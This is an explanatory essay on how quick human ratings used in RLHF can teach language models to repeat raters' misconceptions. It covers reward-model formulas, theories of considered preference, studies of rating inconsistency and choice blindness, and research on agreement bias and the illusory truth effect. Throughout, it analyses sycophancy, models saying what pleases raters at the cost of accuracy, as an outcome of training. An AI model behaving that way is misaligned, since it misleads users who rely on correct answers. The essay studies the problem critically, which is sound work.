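# Why ratings given in the moment train AI models to say what feels right to raters

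## How ratings become a training signal, and the argument to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments about which answers are better. Companies use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue almost any text, but it isn't yet a dependable assistant. RLHF is part of post-training, the later stage that turns it into one.

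The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not have written it. Lambert gives this as a core reason why human choices are useful training data in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Developers collect these choices and fit a formula to them. But people mostly choose quickly, before checking anything, so a choice can reflect what the person already believed. Training may then teach the model to repeat that belief.

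### Collecting a comparison

A rater is anyone who judges model answers for training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user who clicks thumbs up or down. The data usually consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Google Cloud's customer guide, *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, describes each record as a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but Lambert notes that the researchers reduced each rating to which answer was better before training on it.

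*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail. To build InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, the team hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so contractors usually had to guess what a stranger wanted. The team told them to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

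Ordinary users supply ratings too. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In both cases, the rater is the person who asked the question. Some companies train on these ratings, while others use them only to compare models.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether sugar makes children hyperactive. Answer A says yes, because sugar gives children a rush of energy that has to go somewhere. Answer B correctly says that controlled trials found no such effect. The two answers are equally polite and about equally long. The rater has always believed that sugar makes children wild, and birthday parties seemed to confirm it, so the rater picks A. The dataset records the question, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, but not the rater's reasons or prior beliefs.

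That choice is an in-the-moment rating, a judgment made where the answer appears, before the rater has checked facts, reflected or seen results. Speed matters less to the definition than the missing check, so a contractor who thinks about two answers for ten minutes without looking anything up has still given an in-the-moment rating. It is also called in-context feedback, where "in-context" means "given on the spot". This is unrelated to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The contrast throughout is with the rater's considered preference, meaning what the rater would prefer after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over.

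### From choices to scores

Training needs a number for each answer, and raters have supplied only choices. Developers bridge the gap with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual next step, which is to write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, positive or negative. Then

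$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The right-hand side applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, and a score means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scale until answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

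The formula can also be used to estimate scores from choices. Suppose 100 raters compare the two sugar answers and 70 choose A. The best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 70/30, which puts A about 0.85 points ahead. The calculation doesn't depend on whether A is true. A gets the same lead whether the 70 raters chose it because it was clearer or better argued, or because they already believed what it said.

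In practice most prompts are unique and few answers get 100 votes. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number instead of text. (Older papers call it a preference model.) During training it scores the chosen and the rejected answer in each pair, and pays a penalty of

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}.$$

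If the chosen answer leads by two points, the penalty is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the penalty is about 2.13, and training adjusts the reward model to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the other's. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to predict which answers raters would pick, including answers no rater has read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

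### Training toward high scores

In the last step, the chatbot answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels, so human judgment affected training on them only through the reward model. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes out the resulting objective and analyses it in full. The cycle can then repeat, with raters comparing answers from the newly trained model.

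The rater's choice about sugar nudges the reward model, perhaps toward higher scores for this claim, for answers that confirm common beliefs about children, or just for answers that open with a confident "yes". One comparison cannot settle which of these the reward model learns, but whatever it learns will affect its scores for answers to other people's questions.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

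Post-training now includes more than this form of RLHF. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *DCRL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, distinguishes these rule-based rewards from reward models and gives the examples of matching mathematical answers and running tests on code. Developers also use AI judges, models that compare or grade answers in place of people. Companies now publish specifications of how their models should behave. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes post-training as aimed at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

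Human ratings are still part of training. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the text that went into the model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data as part of post-training for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and user chats as training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and that it and its vendors create training data, but doesn't mention preference ratings. How much weight any of these companies gives to human choices relative to AI judgments is not public, and Lambert calls the balance in the latest models unknown.

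Using an AI judge doesn't necessarily take human raters out of the process either. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes a separate list of grading criteria for each research question. The researchers trained the system on people's choices between reports and found that these choices were its main training signal, supplemented by automated quality scores.

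Checkable rewards do make a difference where they apply. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward from a code test or a proof checker favours wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly. A reward model that favours wrong answers may be working as intended, because its job is to reproduce what raters prefer. The sugar question falls between these cases. It has a correct answer, and a developer who wrote it down in advance could check replies against it. But users ask millions of such questions in their own words, mixed with requests for advice and reassurance, and nobody has written the reference answers.

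### The argument

The worry about ratings given on the spot can now take the form of an argument with five numbered steps.

1. Ratings made on the spot depend on the rater's prior beliefs and quick impressions.
2. They differ systematically from the rater's considered preferences.
3. The difference survives into preference data and reward models.
4. Training enlarges it.
5. So models repeat misconceptions that raters hold or cannot detect.

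The conclusion overlaps with a better-known complaint about chatbots, sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. But a model can say what feels right to raters without agreeing with the user. The user in the sugar example only asked a question and may have no view at all, so a model that answers "yes" is agreeing with the raters.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To test whether prior beliefs affect ratings (step 1), an experimenter can ask several hundred people what they believe about sugar and how sure they are, show them all the same two answers, A and B, and check whether their choices follow their beliefs. If believers and doubters pick B equally often, prior beliefs aren't affecting the ratings, and the argument has to rest on quick impressions alone.

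Step 2 compares a rater's judgment on the spot with the same rater's judgment after reading the trials or living with the advice. The word "systematically" matters because errors from misreading or misclicking go in both directions and largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, while the effect of a belief that most raters share remains however many raters a company hires. The step also assumes that a rater has a considered preference, which is not obvious. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, from a course based on the textbook, that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how someone frames the choice.

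Step 3 can be tested with datasets and reward models. Researchers can count how often raters chose a false answer over a true one. They can also give a reward model matched pairs, one answer endorsing a false belief and the other correcting it, and compare the scores. This step could fail even if the first two steps are right about how fallible raters are, because most comparisons involve no misconception, raters who doubt a misconception offset the votes of those who believe it, and companies screen their raters and tell them to care about truth.

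Step 4 claims that training enlarges a bias as well as passing it on. If 70% of raters favour the sugar myth and the trained model endorses it 70% of the time, training has passed the bias on without enlarging it. Testing for enlargement means comparing the trained model with the one it started from, and checking whether false answers become more common as training pushes harder toward high scores.

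Anyone can test part of step 5 by asking finished models about well-known misconceptions. Tracing a wrong answer back to the ratings is harder, because many web pages also blame sugar for children's behaviour, and a model could have learned the idea from them in pretraining, before any rater saw its answers. A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in the ratings used to train them. It should also cover misconceptions that raters don't hold but fail to catch, as when a rater with no opinion about sugar picks whichever answer sounds more certain.

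## What a considered preference is, and whether raters have one

Step 2 of the argument works only if raters have considered preferences. These preferences are hypothetical, so no dataset contains them. Philosophers and economists developed the idea of a considered preference before chatbots existed. They wanted to say what is good for a person without accepting every passing want or telling the person what to want.

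### Where the idea comes from

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions of the moment. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant information, after reasoning "with the greatest possible care", and in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi later called these "actual" and "informed" preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*.

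Harsanyi tied the distinction to a principle of preference autonomy, which holds that only a person's own wants can be the final test of what is good for them. Saying that someone wants something harmful then means that the want conflicts with what they want at a deeper level. A considered preference therefore differs from a developer's opinion about what raters ought to like. But Harsanyi gave no weight to true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they are.

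In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls worked with judgments that people have actually made. He called a moral judgment considered if the person made it in conditions that favour good judgment, and set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. An outsider can check much of this. For example, a company can find out whether a rater had enough time and no stake in the answer, without guessing what an ideally informed rater would say.

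Richard Brandt and Peter Railton used the hypothetical version and required full information. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed person to want. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk without knowing that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, so a Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

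A considered preference, as step 2 uses the term, is less demanding because it requires only the relevant facts and some thought, rather than all the facts and perfect reasoning. An experimenter can come close to producing one by giving a rater the results of the sugar trials and half an hour to think about them. The term is vaguer as a result, since somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and when the rater has thought enough.

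### Four cases

A rating can fail to reflect the rater's considered preference because the rater believed something false, hurried, or wanted comfort more than truth. These causes roughly match the false beliefs, careless reasoning and strong emotions on Harsanyi's list.

The sugar example is a case of false belief. The rater picked answer A, which blames sugar for children's wild behaviour, but would presumably switch to B after learning about the trials. This assumes that the rater would accept the results, not just read about them, and cares more about getting a correct answer than a familiar one. Most people who ask a factual question do care more about correctness, so B is clearly their considered preference under the definition.

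Suppose a rater compares two proofs of the same theorem. One is elegant and half a page long, but it divides by a quantity that could be zero. The other is three pages long and sound. The rater skims both and picks the short one. This rater knows that nobody can divide by zero and would have caught the error on a second reading, so the rater only lacked time. The case is harder if the rater can't follow either proof, because the considered preference then belongs to a version of the rater with years of extra training, whom nobody can consult. Even so, the sound proof is better for anyone who wants a proof.

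A rater might compare two poems about a dead father, one plain and rhymed, the other dense and unrhymed. The rater picks the plain one at first, comes to prefer the dense one after three readings, and goes back to the plain one a week later. There are few facts to learn here, and what the rater prefers "after thinking it over" depends on when they stop thinking, so the definition of a considered preference may give no single answer.

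In the last case, a user describes months of symptoms to a chatbot. One answer blames stress. The other correctly says that the symptoms fit a serious illness and that the user should see a doctor this week. The user prefers the first. The user's preference after learning the facts is a poor guide here, because learning them destroys the comfort that made the first answer attractive. Following Railton, we can instead ask whether the informed user would want the uninformed one to be told. Almost everyone would say yes if the illness is treatable, but some people would say no if it isn't. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, decline the genetic test for it, some after years of thought. So a wish for comfort over truth can be a considered preference, and a developer can't assume that it is always a lapse.

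### Is there a preference to find?

These cases assume that raters already have preferences that facts and thought can correct. Much psychological research suggests that people often make up their preferences when asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Slovic later called this the construction of preference. People don't carry a complete ranking of options, so they build an answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this literature to RLHF and add an older finding from opinion surveys. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when interviewers asked people the same political questions again much later, many of the answers bore almost no relation to the earlier ones. Such answers, given by respondents who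 had no opinion, are called non-attitudes.

A considered preference need not exist before anyone asks about it, because it is defined as what a rater would prefer after learning and thinking. But the result must not depend much on how the learning and thinking go. A rater could learn about the sugar trials from a doctor, a newspaper or the original papers, in any order and any wording. If the rater would end up preferring B every time, ratings can be measured against that preference. With the poems, a different teacher or mood could produce a different favourite.

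Economists who want policy to follow people's better preferences face a related problem. They often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Critics call this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method assumes a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside an ordinary human psychology, without any psychological explanation of that chooser's rationality. They cite an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is the mistake.

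In their main thought experiment, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that this knowledge settles how to weigh pleasure against health. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing whichever food is displayed more prominently, as Joe does.

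*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a reply to this critique, argues that purified preferences can be the preferences a person would have if their attitudes fitted together, which the paper calls structural rationality. This definition doesn't require an inner reasoner. It works well in the sugar example, where a rater who wants correct answers and accepts the trials but still prefers A has attitudes that don't fit together, and can make them fit by switching to B. It works less well for Joe, who could make his attitudes consistent by settling on either cake or fruit.

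There is also evidence that thinking can make choices worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the first group did worse because analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that changing an attitude after reflection isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed, but argued that people often choose well enough when left alone.

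The jam tasters reflected without learning anything new, so their results are evidence against longer thinking more than against better information. The reflective ratings can be called worse only by comparison with the experts' ratings, since a student who likes a jam isn't wrong about liking it. Still, a developer can't assume that slowing raters down, or making them explain their ratings, will bring those ratings closer to what the raters would prefer if they knew the facts.

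As Infante and colleagues grant, the objections are much weaker when something outside the rater settles which option is better. When energy companies sell the same electricity on different tariffs, hardly anyone disputes that customers want to pay less, so a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Similarly, in the sugar example, the facts make B better than A for a rater who wants a correct answer, whatever the rater feels. Nothing outside the rater settles which poem is better, or answers many questions of value, such as how hard a chatbot should push back when a user plans to cut off a parent. Real comparisons often involve both kinds of question. If one answer is slightly more accurate and the other is kinder, the facts settle only part of the ranking.

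### When raters answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two existing datasets. They sort annotation responses into four categories:

- A non-attitude is a response from a rater who has no preference and answers only because the task demands it.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot, and it can change with whatever seems important at the time.
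- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though it may not be fully settled.

Their main test is whether a rater gives similar answers to equivalent questions. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, some people scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 pairs of conflicting scores, but many involved different replies or different models. In 44 cases the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the scores still differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

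The researchers classed 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a typical constructed preference, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also assigned the categories by judgment, and called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a plausible reason to care about the reply.

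In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, including three pairs in which both prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart about 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In two of the three pairs, though, the average scores were within about a point of each other, so individual swings largely cancelled out. In the reactor pair, one wording averaged 80 and the other 65, a difference that hiring more raters wouldn't remove.

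The paper's headline figures also come from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also report that filtering shifts mean ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale, but that figure (13.19) is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. An appendix counts 17 prompts that flipped when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 that flipped under the reverse filter, which kept only the less consistent ones.

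The filter compares the spread of a rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random sets of the same rater's scores. It also doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 95 therefore looks consistent, while one who carefully separates mild prompts from grave ones can look inconsistent. This may be partly why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

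Repeated scores are firmer evidence. When somebody scores the same reply at both 10 and 100, at least one of the scores is a poor guide to what that person prefers. The person may still have a preference, since a distracted rater could produce the same pattern. Another PRISM rater gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find. A rater who wanted accuracy had the same reason to value the explanation both times.

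Consistent ratings can still measure the wrong thing, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who firmly believes that sugar makes children hyperactive will pick the answer that says so on Monday and again on Friday, whatever the wording or order. The researchers' tests can catch ratings that reflect little or no real opinion, but not ratings based on a firmly held false belief.

### When someone swaps the choice

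Raters can also fail to recognise their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly swapped the face a person had just chosen for the one they had rejected, and most people didn't notice. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In four of each person's 20 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants missed the swap in 182 of these 200 trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

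In 42 trials, participants justified the swapped-in answer with reasons drawn from its content. One had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, and then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". But in 69 trials the reasons fitted the participant's original choice, which was no longer on the screen. Those participants had noticed something real about the answer they preferred, even though they didn't report the swap. Another 71 justifications were too vague to trace to either answer.

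Wu's result suggests that many raters aren't strongly committed to their choices, as one would expect if they formed them on the spot about text they had never seen and would never use. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong or arbitrary, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, and an ordinary dataset would have kept the original choices. Participants also had no second answer to compare with the one they saw, and some may have trusted what the page showed.

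In a separate experiment, Wu tested how unstable choices would affect a reward model by randomly flipping labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Confident errors did not become more common even when half the labels were flipped, because the scores moved closer together. Random instability mostly weakens the training signal, unlike the shared beliefs that step 2 is about.

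### When a first reaction should count anyway

Some ratings deserve weight even if raters gave them little thought. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they try to judge as the system's designers would. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn about the world or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider public.

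Under extension, the rater's own preference doesn't matter, whether or not it is considered. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. Coyne recommends this role for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Such questions have no factual answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds.

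Coyne recommends treating ratings of offensiveness as evidence of community standards. A quick reaction may then be better data than a considered one, because designers want to know how people will take a joke when they come across it, and few readers will research its history first.

Authority works more like voting, where a ballot counts even if the voter hasn't read the manifestos. Coyne applies it to political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. But raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their choices. Forty contractors who passed a screening test don't qualify, nor do users who happen to click thumbs up.

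A rater's unchecked first reaction deserves the least weight on questions of fact. When the question is whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, which is Coyne's example, ratings matter only as evidence of what is true. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent raters makes the majority more reliable only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time, but if a common misconception leaves each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further.

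## Why an answer that fits prior beliefs feels right

Step 1 of the argument is that in-the-moment ratings depend on what raters already believe. This can happen in two ways, which look the same in the data. A rater who picks answer A, which blames sugar, may have reasoned well from little evidence, since someone who can't check an answer has reason to distrust a source that contradicts what seems to be an established fact. Or answer A may have just felt true as the rater read it. A rater who reasons should change the rating when given better evidence, but one who goes by feeling may never look for any.

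### Judging a source by whether it agrees

A tourist who asks a stranger where the Eiffel Tower is and hears that it is in Lyon won't trust the stranger's advice about restaurants. The tourist can't check that advice, so judges it by the answer about the tower, which contradicts a prior belief. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, based a theory of slanted news on this kind of inference. The news consumers in their theory follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Consumers who are unsure how good a newspaper is will think better of it when its reports match what they expected. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore gains by slanting its reports toward its readers' beliefs, even though the slant can leave everyone worse off, including the readers. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a general-audience account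 of the research, such a firm will hesitate to report evidence that conflicts with its customers' attitudes, even if it believes the evidence.

The same calculation works for a rater and a chatbot. Suppose the rater is 80% sure that sugar makes children hyperactive and, before reading the model's answer, thinks it equally likely that the model is always right or that it guesses at random. Imagine 200 equally likely cases in which the model is asked whether sugar has this effect. In 100 of them the model is always right, so the rater expects 80 yes answers and 20 no answers. In the other 100 it guesses, so the rater expects 50 of each. If the answer is yes, 130 cases fit, and the model is reliable in 80 of them, or about 62%. If the answer is no, 70 cases fit, and the model is reliable in only 20, or about 29%. The rater started at 50%, so a yes raises the rater's trust in the model, while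 a no lowers it even though sugar does not make children hyperactive.

For a rater who holds the belief with probability $p$, the two results are

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{p}{p + \frac{1}{2}}, \qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{contradicts}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + \frac{1}{2}}.$$

| How sure the rater is of the belief | Chance the model is reliable if it agrees | Chance the model is reliable if it contradicts |
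|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 44% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% |
| 95% | 66% | 9% |
| 99% | 66% | 2% |

A rater with no opinion on a question learns nothing about the model's reliability from its answer. As the rater's belief gets stronger, a contradiction lowers their estimate of that reliability by much more than agreement raises it. A model that is guessing agrees half the time anyway, so agreement can never raise the estimate above two thirds, but a contradiction can lower it almost to zero.

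Checking the claim before rating can change which answer the rater favors. Suppose the rater consults a reference source that is right 90% of the time and reads there that sugar has no such effect. The rater's belief falls from 80% to about 31%. The rater's estimate of the chance that the model is reliable now rises to 58% if the model answers that sugar has no such effect, and falls to 38% if it answers that sugar does. But a rater who began 99% sure would still be 92% sure after consulting the same source, and would keep marking down the correct answer. Only a conclusive check makes the prior belief irrelevant. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model likewise predicts less slant when consumers get independent evidence about what really happened, which a contractor who moves straight on to the next comparison doesn't get.

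A rater who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up or an overall score is judging one source, much as a reader judges a newspaper. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees answers A and B together. If the two answers contradict each other, the rater trusts both sources equally, and neither answer gives persuasive reasons, then seeing them should leave the rater's belief unchanged. The rater is still 80% sure about sugar, and should choose A, which fits that belief, if they want the correct answer.

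The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that when a firm relies on a supervisor's subjective evaluation, its workers have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, and an employee can work to get a more accurate one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. That encourages hard work as long as the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. An employee who can find out earns more by learning the boss's estimate than by working on a more accurate one.

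In RLHF, the rater is in the boss's position. Training makes answers that scored well more likely, so it can produce the yes-man's behaviour without the model planning it. According to Overcoming Bias, a boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the last moment, but the bosses of real yes-men usually do the reverse. Raters can't hide a widely shared opinion from a system trained on thousands of their choices, because those choices reveal it.

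Prendergast concluded that firms face a trade-off between effort and honesty from workers. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes this, showing that under an optimally designed contract the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. If this is right, conformity comes from a poorly designed reward rather than from subjective judgment itself. But a pairwise comparison is a far simpler reward than such a contract, and it leaves out the rater's prior beliefs.

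### Evidence that people use agreement this way

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people trust a model more when it agrees with them. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own, but never learned whether either was correct. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but in every group it was right on 70%.

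All three groups then saw identical model predictions on ten harder cases. People whose model had always agreed with the majority followed it more often than people whose model had agreed least, by a small to moderate margin (0.34 or 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the measure). They also thought it was more accurate, although it wasn't. In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases. People then relied on the model mostly according to its accuracy, and earlier agreement no longer mattered. The Bayesian account predicts this, because agreement is useful evidence only when people have no better evidence.

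A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. An algorithm agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The level of agreement had almost no effect on how often participants' later predictions matched the algorithm's. Agreement did make people more confident in their predictions, but only when they weren't told the outcomes.

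Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people felt unsure. As the table shows, agreement with a weak belief is only weak evidence of a source's accuracy. Weak evidence adds up over ten cases, though, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. Fogliato and colleagues had also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events it rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, so participants had less to infer from agreement. The sugar example is closer to Lu and Yin's experiment, since the rater feels sure and knows nothing about how accurate the model is.

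### Familiar claims and easy reading

A claim can also feel true without any inference about its source. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information, and people often treat easy reading as a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or faded into it. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when they could read it easily.

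Repetition makes a statement easier to process too. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. A few statements appeared in every session. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of these statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of new statements didn't rise. This increase with repetition, called the illusory truth effect, was as large for false statements as for true ones.

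Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to believe even statements that contradicted what they knew, such as that a sari is a pleated skirt worn by Scots. They proposed that people often judge a statement by how easy it is to process, without consulting their knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines that explanation.

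*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* examines the judgment as it happens, using a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for one answer. Repetition shortened reading times and shifted people toward answering "true" from the start. When the analysis counted reading time as part of the decision, evidence for "true" also built up faster. A rater who has heard about sugar since childhood may therefore be leaning toward answer A before finishing its first sentence.

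The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem truer, is among the better-supported findings of this kind. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants, partly out of concern that journals had favoured positive results. Earlier estimates had put the effect at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but many of the older papers left out figures needed to calculate it properly. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 truth judgments over five sessions and found that some people are consistently more swayed by repetition than others. The effect can disappear when experimenters tell people to focus on accuracy. Companies can easily give raters the same instruction,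 though it may help less with a claim a rater has heard for decades.

Other findings in this area have held up less well. In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people found statements truer when the wording was concrete rather than abstract. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements*, repeated the experiment twice with larger samples and published their plans in advance. Both times the effect was much smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. So some features that make an answer read smoothly may not make raters believe it.

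### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People tend to be lenient with arguments whose conclusions they already accept, which is known as belief bias. Answer A claims that sugar gives children a rush of energy that "has to go somewhere", which explains very little, but a rater who already accepts the conclusion may not notice how weak the argument is.

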